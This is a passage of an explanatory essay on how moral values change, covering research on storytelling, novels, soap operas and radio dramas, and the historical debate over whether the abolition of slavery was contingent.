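The study is better evidence that family institutions shape values than that competition selected those values. Connolly and colleagues give a clearer example of competition. They argue that Canada and most of South America have family patterns like those of western Europe because of colonialism, not early bishops. Conquest spread the norms there, whatever had originally produced them. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of Schulz's co-authors, denies that weaker family ties are better and notes that close families provide a financial safety net.

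Competition is a poor explanation for recent changes in sexual and family norms. Societies that came to accept contraception, childlessness and later marriage tend to have fewer children, so these norms can't have spread by making their followers outnumber everyone else. They could have spread through imitation, but then the explanation depends on what made them attractive.

### What would happen if conditions changed

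The table shows what each explanation implies for three possible changes. Most of these predictions are inferences from the mechanisms, not forecasts by the explanations' proponents.

| Cause | Prosperity falls | Competition between groups weakens | Human labour is rarely needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Norms against disgusting or upsetting acts persist | Little change | Little change, unless people have less contact with one another |
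| Security | New generations value order and obedience more | More self-expression if there are fewer wars | Depends on whether people still have a secure income |
| Social movements | More grievances, but less money and time to organise | Rulers have less reason to fear that unrest will weaken them | Strikes lose their force, so movements win less often |
| Honour | Little change | Shame before outsiders loses some of its force | People may seek respect for something other than work |
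| Hidden opinions | A shock could start a cascade in either direction | Little change | Dissent is safer if there is no job to lose, but riskier if income depends on the state |
| Competition | Norms that help groups survive hardship gain ground | Costly norms last longer, and drift matters more | Norms that make people productive workers lose their advantage |

The need for labour may also affect family norms. Passmore and Watts cite research showing that kinship ties today often weaken when people can move for work and support themselves on wages. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, people might depend on their relatives again and have more reason to value loyalty and obedience.

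The World Values Survey can't show which of these causes matters most, because its interviews began in 1981, and since then most countries have grown richer and every country has continued to need workers. Anyone who uses these data to predict that emancipative values will keep rising is assuming that both conditions will continue, or that neither caused the rise.

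## How stories carry values and when they change them

When people pass on a moral norm, they usually also tell stories about someone who kept or broke it and what happened next. Researchers claim that such stories preserve values by carrying them from one generation to the next. They also make a separate claim that stories change values, for example by making an unfamiliar way of life look normal.

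The same story can carry old values and change others. In Samuel Richardson's novel *Pamela* (1740), a young maid resists her employer's attempts to seduce her, and he eventually marries her. The plot upholds the old rule against sex before marriage, but to enjoy it, wealthy readers had to care what a servant felt, which was less common.

### Why people remember and retell stories

Stories are easy to remember because one event leads to the next. Bower and Clark (1969), in *Narrative Stories as Mediators for Serial Learning*, gave students 12 lists of ten unrelated nouns. Some students made up a story to link the words in each list, while others studied the lists for the same time without making up stories. When asked to recall all the lists at the end, the storytellers remembered 93 percent of the words and the others 13 percent. Mar and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Comprehension of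 Narrative Versus Expository Texts*, combined studies with more than 33,000 participants and found that people understand and remember stories better than essays.

People also seek stories out. *The Cognitive Foundations of Fictional Stories* cites data showing that people in the United States, China, Mexico and France spend more time on novels, films, games and other fiction than on socialising or shopping. People who retell a good story only to entertain their friends therefore repeat its norms too.

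However, people change stories when they retell them. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described how English readers retold a Native American story about a warrior who joins a party of ghosts. They turned canoes into boats and left out or explained away what they found strange. Storytellers can change the moral of a story in the same way, so a society's stories may match its values because people adjusted the stories to fit.

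### Storytellers among the Agta

The most detailed study of stories and cooperation is of the Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering in the Philippines. For *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) asked three elders for stories they normally told. In one, the male sun and the female moon fight over who should light the sky. The moon proves just as strong, so they agree that the sun will light the day and the moon the night. In another, a winged ant looks for friends among birds and butterflies, who turn her away. She returns to the other ants, who make her their queen.

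Smith and colleagues think the first story promotes equality between the sexes and the second promotes loyalty to the group. They also classified 89 stories from seven foraging societies and found that about 70 percent dealt with how people should behave towards one another.

They propose that such stories help people coordinate. Each hunter needs to know that meat should be shared and to expect that the others know it too. When a whole camp hears the same story, everyone learns the norm and knows that everyone else has heard it.

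To test this, the researchers asked 297 people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers in their camp. Then 290 adults received up to ten tokens, each worth about one meal of rice, and decided privately whether to keep each token or give it to someone else in the camp. On average they kept 63 percent.

People shared more in camps where members were more often named as good storytellers. A camp's score was the percentage of members who named a given person, averaged across everyone in the camp. Each additional percentage point was associated with giving away 2.2 percentage points more rice. Scores ranged from 3 to 21 percent, so the predicted gap in sharing between the lowest- and highest-scoring camps is about 39 points. The estimate is imprecise, and the gap could be as small as 9 points.

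When the Agta named the people they would most like to live with, being a skilled storyteller nearly doubled someone's odds of being chosen, while a reputation for fishing raised them by half. Skilled storytellers also received more rice in the game and had, on average, about half a child more than other people of the same age and sex. These rewards could explain why people work at telling stories well even though the whole camp shares the benefit.

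Smith and colleagues call their findings "largely correlational". Friendly camps may simply spend more evenings telling stories. The result did not seem to come from people knowing one another better, which the researchers could check in 11 of the camps. But they measured people's reputations, not which stories people told or how often. They could have got the same results if good storytellers made camp life more pleasant whatever their stories were about.

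The study is also much more about how stories preserve values than how they change them. The Agta already share food widely and treat one another as equals, so stories about sharing and equality support their existing norms.

### Folklore and present-day attitudes

In *Folklore*, Michalopoulos and Xue (2021) looked for links between traditional stories and values on a much larger scale. They used a catalogue by the folklorist Yuri Berezkin that records where 2,564 motifs appear among the oral traditions of 958 societies. A motif is an element that recurs in many tales, such as an animal that tricks a stronger one. To check that the catalogue reflects how people lived, they compared it with known facts about each society. Groups in earthquake zones, for example, had more motifs about earthquakes.

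They then used software and human readers to classify the motifs by theme, and compared the themes with people's attitudes and behaviour today. Women tend to have a lower position in societies whose traditional tales show men as dominant and women as submissive. People trust one another more where tricksters in the tales usually get punished. They take fewer risks and are less likely to start businesses where challenges in the tales tend to end badly.

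These patterns also appeared among the children of immigrants, so present laws and national wealth are unlikely to be the whole explanation, as with Schulz and colleagues' findings on family institutions. But parents also pass on values through praise, punishment and example, and they may tell the tales that fit the values they already have, so the patterns don't show that the stories preserve the values. The study is good evidence that stories and values last together for generations, but it can't show how much faster the values would have faded without the stories.

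### Novels and human rights

The best-known argument that stories change values comes from the historian Lynn Hunt. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), she tries to explain why rights that few people had recognised came to seem obvious. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 listed the rights of Englishmen, but in 1776 Thomas Jefferson called it self-evident that all men have rights.

Attitudes to torture changed just as fast. In the 1760s, the French writer Voltaire protested against the wrongful execution of Jean Calas, a Protestant whom the authorities had broken on the wheel. At first Voltaire objected to the verdict and did not think the method worth mentioning. Some years later he called the method inhuman. By the 1780s, most educated Europeans condemned torture.

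Hunt thinks novels written as letters prepared the change, above all Richardson's *Pamela* and *Clarissa* and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie*. These novels were very popular. According to The American Prospect, a French cleric complained in 1742 that every house had a copy of *Pamela*. Because no narrator stood between the characters and the reader, people felt they were looking at real letters. The philosopher Denis Diderot caught himself shouting warnings to Richardson's characters.

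Readers who followed servants and middle-class girls in this way learned that such people had inner lives like their own. Hunt argues that this strengthened the beliefs that each person is a separate individual with a right to their own body and that other people feel what we feel. Someone who held both beliefs would be less willing to tolerate torture and more willing to accept equal rights. In a lecture reported in Harvard Gazette's *The literary roots of human rights* (2008), Hunt said the lesson is "that equality has to be learned."

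In her view, granting rights to one group then made it harder to deny them to others. After French revolutionaries granted full civil rights to Protestants, they found it hard to refuse them to Jews and later, for a time, to enslaved people in the colonies.

Hunt accepts that human rights had several causes, but critics doubt that novels were an important one. The historian David Bell, in the London Review of Books, notes that other arts changed in the same decades. Actors stopped addressing the audience and began to behave as if nobody was watching, and painters showed people absorbed in their own affairs. Either audiences learned the same lesson from several arts, or something else had changed what they wanted. Bell suspects that religion matters a great deal. People who saw humans mainly as wretched sinners were unlikely to find it self-evident that humans had many natural rights.

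Bell also asks why the idea appealed to people who read no novels. In 1790, a speaker in Toulouse explained equal rights in the local dialect to National Guardsmen who probably didn't even speak standard French. Peasants and artisans like these defended the Revolution, while many leaders on the other side read novels. Ordinary people might have got the idea from leaders who had learned it from books, but that wouldn't explain why they liked it so much. Their own experience of injustice is at least as plausible a reason.

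The historian Samuel Moyn, in The Nation, sees only a loose connection between sympathy and rights. Talk of rights had older sources in Stoic philosophy, Christian natural law and seventeenth-century social contract theory. Sympathy also does little to explain why the declarations of the time protected private property, free speech and freedom of worship.

Moyn's objection does not undermine Hunt's argument about torture, because the whole issue with torture is bodily suffering. Novels may have helped to end judicial torture in the eighteenth century, but the practice had also declined after the fall of Rome, so it can fade without them.

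Another difficulty is that male readers wept over the heroine of Clarissa, yet the American revolutionaries did not even consider full civil rights for women, and the French considered and rejected them. Hunt replies that the promise of equal rights survives even when people deny it, so later campaigners could appeal to it. That may well be true, but the declarations would then deserve more of the credit than the novels.

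### Cooperation in plays before revolutions

If fiction helped prepare people for revolution, its content should have changed beforehand. *The psychological origins of the first modern revolutions* (ENS, 2020) describes a test of this by Mauricio Martins and Nicolas Baumard of the École normale supérieure in Paris. They analysed about 2,000 English and French plays from three centuries and compared how often the playwrights used words related to cooperation and to dominance.

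Word counts from old texts can mislead because words change meaning. In *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences*, Martins and Baumard (2022) start with a few obvious words and use software to find others that appear in similar contexts in the texts themselves. For example, a modern dictionary lists "brawn" as a synonym for strength, but in the old plays it appears mostly near words like "veal" and "gingerbread", so it doesn't belong on a list of words about dominance.

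They recommend a score such as

(cooperation words − dominance words) / (cooperation words + dominance words).

A play with 30 cooperation words and 20 dominance words would score 0.2. With 35 and 15, it would score 0.4. Using a ratio avoids mistaking a general increase in emotional language for an increase in cooperation.

Over the long run, cooperation words became more common relative to dominance words in both England and France. The increase sped up before the English Civil War began in 1642 and again before the French Revolution of 1789. Income per head generally grew before the use of cooperation words did. Martins and Baumard think that people who no longer worry about their next meal can risk trusting others, and that this change in outlook helped bring about the revolutions.

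Two revolutions are a small sample, and a trend that rises for three centuries will precede almost any event. The argument would be stronger if plays in countries that had no revolution showed no such increase. Martins and Baumard also warn that word lists like theirs need further checks to establish what they measure. They suggest checking, for example, whether the scores separate tragedies from comedies as expected.

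Even if the result holds up, it gives Hunt little support, because the study treats plays as evidence of what authors and audiences already wanted. *Reproductive Strategies and Romantic Love in Early Modern Europe*, a study of tenderness in plays from the same period, makes the same assumption openly. *Why and How Did Narrative Fictions Evolve* argues that growing prosperity changes people's preferences, which affects the fiction they enjoy. On this view, the plays changed because people had changed, which fits Inglehart's theory about growing up safe better than a theory about the influence of stories. To show that stories change people, researchers need cases where people came across a story for reasons unrelated to their values.

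### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Brazilian television is one such case. The network Globo, whose evening soap operas drew huge audiences, reached different parts of the country in different years between the 1960s and the 1990s. Over roughly the same period, the average number of children per woman fell from 6.3 to 2.3.

Families in the soap operas were much smaller than real ones. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) examined 115 of the shows and found that 72 percent of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21 percent had one. They compared births in the same areas before and after the Globo signal arrived. Once women could watch, their probability of giving birth in a given year fell by about 0.5 percentage points, or 5 percent. The fall was larger among poorer women.

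Television could have produced this result in other ways, such as through news, advertising or giving people something else to do in the evening. La Ferrara and colleagues have three pieces of evidence that the stories mattered. A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no similar effect. Births had not already started to fall faster in the years just before the signal arrived, as they might have if Globo had expanded first into areas that were modernising. And parents named their children after the characters. In areas that could receive Globo, the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a current leading character about 33 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent in areas that could not.

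This is strong evidence that fiction can change how people live, even without an explicit lesson. But births per woman fell by more than 60 percent in four decades, and the effect was small by comparison, so most of the decline must have had other causes, such as schooling and city life. The study also measured only births, so it is unclear whether opinions changed. Women may have come to want smaller families, or they may have wanted them already and learned from the soap operas that others would not look down on them.

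### Radio dramas and perceived norms

A field experiment in Rwanda separated these two possibilities. During the 1994 genocide, radio broadcasters had urged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Ten years later, a Dutch organisation began producing *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera about two villages in conflict. Some characters fall in love with people from the other village and speak out against leaders who call for violence.

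Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, randomly assigned about a dozen communities to hear either *New Dawn* or a soap opera about health. The listeners included survivors of the genocide and prisoners accused of taking part in it. They listened in groups for a year.

*New Dawn* changed what listeners thought others in their community accepted or expected, including on marriage between groups, trust and open disagreement. It did little to change listeners' own beliefs about prejudice and violence.

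Their behaviour changed too. At the end of the year, each group received a stereo and recordings of the programme to share. Groups that had heard the health drama usually put a local official in charge of them. The *New Dawn* groups were more likely to argue about what to do and then decide to manage them together.

The estimates are uncertain because there were so few communities, and people in Rwanda may have had reason to be careful about what they told an interviewer. The stereo is useful evidence because the researchers could watch what people did with it. The result also fits Smith and colleagues' suggestion that people learn from a shared story what others know. If Kuran is right that people hide opinions because they fear their neighbours, a drama that the whole village hears together could lead people to voice those opinions without changing anyone's mind.

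*Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (Green, Wilke and Cooper, 2020) reports a similar pattern in a later, larger experiment. More than 10,000 people attended film screenings in 112 Ugandan villages. In villages chosen at random, the audience also saw short dramas that discouraged violence against women and encouraged people to report it. Several months later, these viewers were no less likely than the others to say that such violence was sometimes acceptable. However, they were much more willing to report it, especially the women, and fewer women had experienced it.

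Stories can also change private attitudes. In *A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage*, Donald Green, who worked on the Ugandan study, and colleagues tested a radio drama about a girl whose father wants to marry her off. Listeners in rural Tanzania became more opposed to forced marriage, and a smaller effect remained after 15 months.

Surveys of private opinion would have missed most of what happened in Rwanda and Uganda. It is less clear how long such changes last. If people still privately accept the old norm, a new story or a new leader might convince them just as quickly that their neighbours have gone back to it.

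### Whether fiction makes readers more empathetic

Hunt thinks novels taught readers to imagine other people's feelings, which goes beyond changing perceived norms. *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (Kidd and Castano, 2013) seemed to show that a few pages were enough. In five experiments, people read a short piece of literary fiction, popular fiction or non-fiction, or read nothing. They then took tests such as judging what someone was feeling from a photograph of their eyes. Those who had read literary fiction did better.

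Other researchers could not replicate this result. Panero and colleagues tested nearly 800 people and found no benefit (*Does Reading a Single Passage of Literary Fiction Really Improve Theory of Mind?*, 2016). Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 prominent experiments with larger samples (*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, 2018). They replicated 13 of the results, but not Kidd and Castano's.

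Fiction may still have a slight effect. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018), in *Fiction Reading Has a Small Positive Impact on Social Cognition*, pooled 14 studies and found an average improvement of about 0.15 standard deviations. If that is right, about 56 percent of fiction readers would score above the average person who had not read fiction, compared with 50 percent if fiction had no effect. A larger analysis by Wimmer and colleagues (2024) found an effect of about the same size on cognitive abilities.

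These experiments are a weak test of Hunt's idea. *Clarissa* is one of the longest novels in English, and its first readers spent weeks or months with it. *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* notes earlier research in which stories increased empathy mainly among readers who became deeply absorbed in them. It is hard to become that absorbed in a few pages read in a laboratory.

It is also hard to tell how fiction affects people by studying lifelong readers. Panero and colleagues found that lifelong readers tend to be better at judging feelings, but they may read novels because people already interest them. Work cited in the study of romantic love has the same problem. People who enjoy romantic fiction are also more likely to want a relationship, but they may enjoy the fiction because they want one.

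Someone can judge what another person feels without caring about it, as a skilled swindler does. Evidence on whether fiction makes people treat others better is thin and mixed. *Reading prosocial content in books and adolescents' prosocial behavior* mentions three studies of whether fiction improves people's attitudes and behaviour towards animals. One found a positive effect and two found a negative one.

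### Stories that spread cruelty

The film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) presents the founders of the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist group, as heroes who save the South from Black men, whom it portrays as violent and stupid. It was the first American blockbuster. For five years it toured the country as a "roadshow", so it reached different counties at different times.

Ang (2023), in *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate*, used the dates when the film reached each county much as La Ferrara and colleagues used the arrival of the Globo signal. Lynchings and race riots rose about fivefold in a county around the time the film arrived. The roadshow may have gone to places where racism was already growing, so to study longer-term effects Ang used the locations of theatres that had opened before the film came out. He found that the film increased local support for the Klan in the 1920s.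 Counties on the tour still have more hate crimes and hate groups than other counties.

The sudden rise in violence is the best evidence that the film was to blame, because few other causes would have reached each county on the same schedule as the film. The link to hate groups a century later is less certain, because towns with theatres in 1914 differed in many ways from towns without them, and some of those differences may have lasted.

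The film relied on its audience's empathy. In one of its most famous scenes, a young white woman jumps to her death to escape a Black man pursuing her. *Pamela* and *Clarissa* also win sympathy for a young woman in danger from a man, but in the film that sympathy becomes a reason to hate a whole race, because the film-makers made the man stand for all Black men and gave him no inner life. Moyn notes something similar in the French Revolution, when petitioners from Paris urged the legislature to be inhuman out of pity and love for humanity.

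Stories therefore cause moral change, but that change is not necessarily progress. The makers of the dramas in Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania chose to promote norms that most readers will welcome. These experiments don't show that better norms make better stories. Eriksson and Strimling's theory gives a reason why arguments about harm and fairness would win more often than they lose, but either side can use the qualities that make a story spread, such as suspense, a clear villain and a memorable ending.

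Moral progress may be more likely in a society where many people can tell stories, including those whom other stories leave out or misrepresent. If most stories come from a single source, such as a television network or an AI system, values are likely to shift towards those the source promotes. Black Americans, for example, could not answer *The Birth of a Nation* on equal terms. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People campaigned against the film and got it banned in a few places. In 1920, the Black director Oscar Micheaux released *Within Our Gates*, in which a white mob lynches a Black couple, but censors demanded cuts and some cinemas refused to show it.

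## Whether the abolition of slavery could have failed to happen

Legal slavery existed in most civilisations from the beginning of recorded history, but no country permits it today. Arguments, stories and a mass movement all helped to end it. Some historians think abolition could easily have failed to happen, though it seems a good candidate for an inevitable moral change, if there are any.

### What contingency means

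An outcome is contingent if a change in earlier events could easily have changed it. Every outcome is contingent in a trivial sense, so the useful question is how contingent it was. The philosopher William MacAskill uses abolition as a main example in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, he measures contingency by whether an outcome would have occurred anyway, and for how long.

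How likely abolition was depends heavily on the period considered. Suppose that each generation has a 5 percent chance of starting a successful movement against slavery. The chance that one begins within four generations, or about a century, is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent. Within forty generations, or about a millennium, it is 87 percent. Someone who calls abolition a fluke and someone who calls it nearly certain could therefore both be right if they have different periods in mind.

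We have only indirect evidence about whether abolition could have failed. Abolition looks more likely if several societies reached it independently or if slavery was already losing money, and less likely if the same moral ideas had circulated for centuries without effect or if the decisive votes depended on luck.

### From Quaker dissent to emancipation

Doubts about slavery are very old. Late Roman thinkers called it contrary to nature, and in sixteenth-century Spain the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans. But the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* (2006) is MacAskill's main authority, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that before the eighteenth century free people attacked particular practices but did not organise to end slavery everywhere.

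The Quakers, a Protestant group also called the Society of Friends, were the first community to question slavery consistently. From the 1680s, some Quakers in the American colonies argued that owning slaves required violence, which their pacifism forbade, and encouraged wealth and pride. Quakers had no priesthood that could silence dissenters. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes one dissenter, Benjamin Lay, who saw slavery in Barbados and spent years staging protests to shame Quaker slaveholders. In the 1760s and 1770s, the Quakers began to expel members who would not give up their slaves.

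It mattered where these Quakers lived. In Pennsylvania and its neighbours, enslaved people usually made up 5 to 10 percent of the population and did the same work as poor whites, so criticising slavery did not mean attacking the whole economy. Barbados also had many Quakers, but its economy depended on slave-grown sugar, and other colonists quickly silenced the dissenters.

Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker, took the message to outsiders by sending pamphlets across the colonies and England. The quarrel that led to the American Revolution helped him. When colonists claimed natural rights, British writers called them hypocrites for owning slaves, and colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Brown points out that neither side was proposing abolition. But blaming an opponent for slavery implied that people had chosen it and could stop, and that opposing it was a sign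 of virtue.

In 1787, activists in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, made this his life's work. Britain soon filled with antislavery pamphlets, poems and sermons, and many people stopped buying slave-grown sugar. In Manchester, two-thirds of the eligible men signed the first petition, according to a historian discussed in The New York Review of Books. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the campaign.

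Political events that had little to do with slavery revived the abolition campaign. After the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, a government took office that included several long-standing opponents of the slave trade. It lasted only about a year, but Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Campaigners had expected slavery itself to decline once no new captives arrived. When it didn't, they pressed for gradual, and later immediate, emancipation. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise and weakened the slaveholders' allies in Parliament. The next year, almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. It paid the owners £20 million in compensation but gave the enslaved people none, and it kept them in conditions close to slavery, as "apprentices", until 1838.

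Britain also put pressure on other countries. Between 1816 and 1865 it spent about £12 million patrolling the African coast, seizing ships, and bribing or forcing governments to sign treaties. The historian David Eltis estimates that without this pressure, traders would have shipped about 290,000 more Africans across the Atlantic, on top of the roughly 2.25 million who arrived between 1811 and 1860. If he is right, Britain kept about one in nine of the people who would otherwise have been shipped from being taken. The reviewer of his book thinks Eltis gives too little weight to the longer-term effects, such as encouraging abolitionists abroad. Legal slavery still took more than a century to disappear. According to MacAskill, Ethiopia abolished it in 1942, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1980.

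### Revolts by enslaved people

Enslaved people resisted slavery long before any Quaker opposed it. They ran away, founded free settlements in the backcountry and sometimes killed their owners, who used mutilation and terror to keep control. In 1791, a revolt began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, probably the most profitable slave colony in the Americas. The rebels won, ended slavery there and founded Haiti. An essay in Bunk about the historian Eric Williams credits this revolution with leading to abolition elsewhere, a view that C. L. R. James developed in *The Black Jacobins*.

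Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill credits people who changed others' morals and neglects revolution, war and the payments that bought off slaveholders. MacAskill does not mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian rebels, or Abraham Lincoln. MacAskill explains that he wanted to study the surprising parts of the story. Enslaved people had always fought for their freedom, so he thinks we need to explain why people who benefited from slavery turned against it.

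This is a good reason for studying the Quakers, but it leaves a gap in the argument for contingency. If resistance was constant, slavery had some chance of ending in each generation even without a campaign by free people. Haiti shows that the chance was real, but it was small, since no earlier revolt had permanently ended a slave system.

Revolts also helped some of the campaigns by free people and hurt others. MacAskill reports that a rebellion in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 helped convince members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. In France, Brown thinks the revolutions at home and in Haiti led people to associate abolitionism with bloodshed. France abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon reversed the law in 1802, and slavery was not permanently abolished until 1848.

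### The case that abolition depended on luck

Brown's case rests on how often people fail to act on their moral views. The idea of natural rights had existed for centuries, but few Europeans had applied it to enslaved Africans. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown compares this with eating meat, which he does despite believing it is unethical. He thinks most people live with such inconsistencies indefinitely, so a movement that acts on its principles is the exception that needs explaining.

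Brown attributes much of abolition's success to the American Revolution. Without it, almost everyone with power in the British Empire would have continued to benefit from slavery, and politicians would have had no reason to use the issue against one another. An undivided empire would also have had a larger slaveholding lobby. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown emphasises how unusual the circumstances were, while MacAskill emphasises the choices that activists made. The difference matters because if the circumstances were the main cause, other activists might have taken the place of those who happened to come forward.

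Brown's statements also vary in strength. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth. In the other interview he says only that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable, and declines to call it unlikely. He consistently thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that the birth of a movement was the least likely step. From 1787 to 1838 Britain had an antislavery lobby with wide public support, which could wait for a favourable government. On this view, the political accidents of 1806 and 1832 mostly affected when abolition happened. The historian Michael Taylor is less sure. According to MacAskill, he argues that the campaign for emancipation might have stalled if it had not succeeded before its leaders William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay died in the 1830s.

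Brown also argues that nothing like the abolitionist movement had existed before, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Steam-powered factories were also new, and Brown finds the growth of industry less surprising than the end of slavery. To show that something new was unlikely, one must also show that the conditions for it had often been present without producing it. Brown can show that the moral ideas had often been present without producing such a movement, but not that they had often been present in an industrialising country with newspapers and widespread literacy.

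### Whether slavery was dying anyway

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery when it stopped being useful. He thought the Caribbean colonies had been declining since American independence, with exhausted soil, heavy debts and more sugar than they could sell. British manufacturers wanted free trade and no longer wished to protect the planters.

The historian Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had abolished a thriving business because the public demanded it. According to The New York Review of Books, Drescher used trade statistics, which had also been an important source for Williams. They show that trade with the Caribbean colonies rose sharply from the early 1780s to 1800, and that its share of British overseas trade began its long decline only well after 1807. Eltis's figures support Drescher's argument. British sugar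 consumption grew by 80 percent between 1785 and 1805. At the start of the nineteenth century, the British colonies grew more than half of the sugar that the North Atlantic nations consumed, and they had fertile land that more captives could have cultivated.

Most specialists now reject the claim that falling profits caused abolition. But Drescher has not explained why so many people at the time believed the colonies were declining. Some older colonies, such as Barbados, had real difficulties, and observers may have judged the rest by them.

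Eltis also suggests a subtler link between capitalism and abolition. In the seventeenth century and much of the eighteenth, Britain's rulers thought people worked hard only if wages were low and vagrancy laws were harsh. Some respected thinkers proposed enslaving beggars. As the home market grew, employers began to see that better-paid workers would work harder and buy more goods. Slavery then conflicted with their idea of a healthy economy, even though it still made money. If Eltis is right, industrial growth made abolition more likely by changing beliefs. Drescher's trade figures can't rule out this explanation. Brown thinks historians need to look again at why abolition and industrialisation happened in the same country at the same time.

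Slavery might also have become unprofitable later, as machines took over heavy work. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up for that reason. Elsewhere, enslaved people served as domestic servants, soldiers and officials, and many owners kept slaves for sex or status. Machines would not have ended all these uses. Economic change could have greatly reduced slavery without leading every country to outlaw it.

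### Whether the arguments were bound to win

Slavery is one of the clearest cases of harm, unfairness and lost liberty, so moral argument theory predicts that opinion will move against it. British petitions fit this prediction, since by 1833 more than 250 people signed for immediate emancipation for each person who signed against it. MacAskill attributes to Eltis the related view that once people in north-western Europe accepted equal rights, the need for consistency pushed them towards abolition.

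Brown accepts that antislavery writers constantly condemned cruelty and appealed to equality, but he thinks the campaign helped create the concern for suffering that supposedly explains it. For example, the Royal Navy turned against flogging sailors partly because of the outcry over the whipping of slaves. He also traces the nineteenth-century women's rights movement directly to the antislavery campaign.

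Brown's account and moral argument theory are more compatible than they look. In Eriksson and Strimling's model, an opinion with better arguments gains support only if people discuss the issue, and British politicians hardly discussed slavery until the quarrel with America. The theory could therefore explain why the campaign won over the British public so completely, while Brown explains why it began when it did. The two would still differ on how long slavery could have gone largely undiscussed.

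British opinion is an easy test of the arguments against slavery, because few of the people who signed petitions owned slaves or knew anyone who did. Discussion did not persuade the slaveholders of the American South, and the United States ended slavery only through a civil war.

### Whether a hundred countries count as a hundred cases

Every country has now outlawed slavery, but most did not decide independently, so their decisions are much closer to one observation than to a hundred as evidence that societies tend to reject it. Brown says that no country abolished slavery without the example or the force of the British Empire, and that Portugal, France and the Netherlands ended their slave trades under British pressure. Haiti is an exception, since its people had freed themselves before Britain banned even the slave trade.

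Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much information related cases contain:

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of countries and *ρ* is the average correlation between their outcomes. If 100 countries are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and they count as 100 cases. They count as about nine if *ρ* is 0.1 and two if *ρ* is 0.5. If they all follow one leader, *ρ* is 1 and they count as one.

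If a country abolished slavery because British arguments convinced its people, that is some evidence that the arguments are persuasive, but not if the country gave in to British gunboats. Persuasion and force are hard to tell apart afterwards, because people often come to believe in what they once did under pressure. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

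This removes what looked like strong evidence that abolition was bound to happen, but it doesn't show that abolition was an accident. The many slave societies that never produced an abolitionist movement, from ancient Greece to Korea, developed more independently of one another, and they show that slavery can last a very long time. But none of them was industrialising. Britain is the only society that industrialised without another to copy, and it also led the campaign against slavery.

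Recent survey trends raise the same problem. In the village example, we could tell drift from selection because the hundred villages changed independently. Suppose acceptance of cohabitation had risen in all 34 of the countries that Strimling and colleagues studied. If the countries were independent and each was equally likely to go up or down, the odds against this would be about 17 billion to one. If their trends had a correlation of 0.3, the 34 countries would count as only about three independent ones, and the chance of all of them rising would be roughly one in eight. The 0.3 is invented, but the countries are certainly not independent.

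Comparing issues helps, since a shared influence would not explain why some opinions rose faster than others. Even so, Western liberalism could have spread tolerance of homosexuality, divorce and abortion around the world together, and individualizing arguments support much of that tolerance. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries have moved apart on these questions, so any such influence reached them very unevenly.

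### Histories that did not happen

MacAskill and Moorhouse take the idea of a single wave seriously, suggesting that modern values might be less individualistic if China had had the industrial revolution, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Forethought presents this as one of several possible explanations for the spread of liberal values. The others are that modern economies favour such values, and that global trade rewards countries for conforming. The essay does not test these explanations against one another, but historians can test parts of them.

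The Chinese case requires that China had a realistic chance of industrialising first and that its values would have survived the change. Historians disagree about whether China had that chance. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence*, argued that Europe pulled ahead late. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry, whom Mäkelä (2026) interviewed, compares Europe with the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, and dates the split to about 1700. If Broadberry is right, China could have industrialised first only if history had changed well before the first factories.

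Inglehart's theory implies that a rich China would have become more individualistic even without Western influence. Schulz and colleagues' work on the family suggests that Europe was already unusual before it industrialised, which makes a different outcome in China more plausible. Hong Kong grew rich, and its acceptance of homosexuality has risen more slowly than Canada's, but Britain governed it until 1997, so it can't show what an industrial China would have valued without Western influence. The history of slavery in China gives a little support to the view that abolition was contingent. MacAskill notes that several Chinese rulers tried to restrict or abolish slavery, that it returned under new dynasties, and that China finally abolished it only in 1909.

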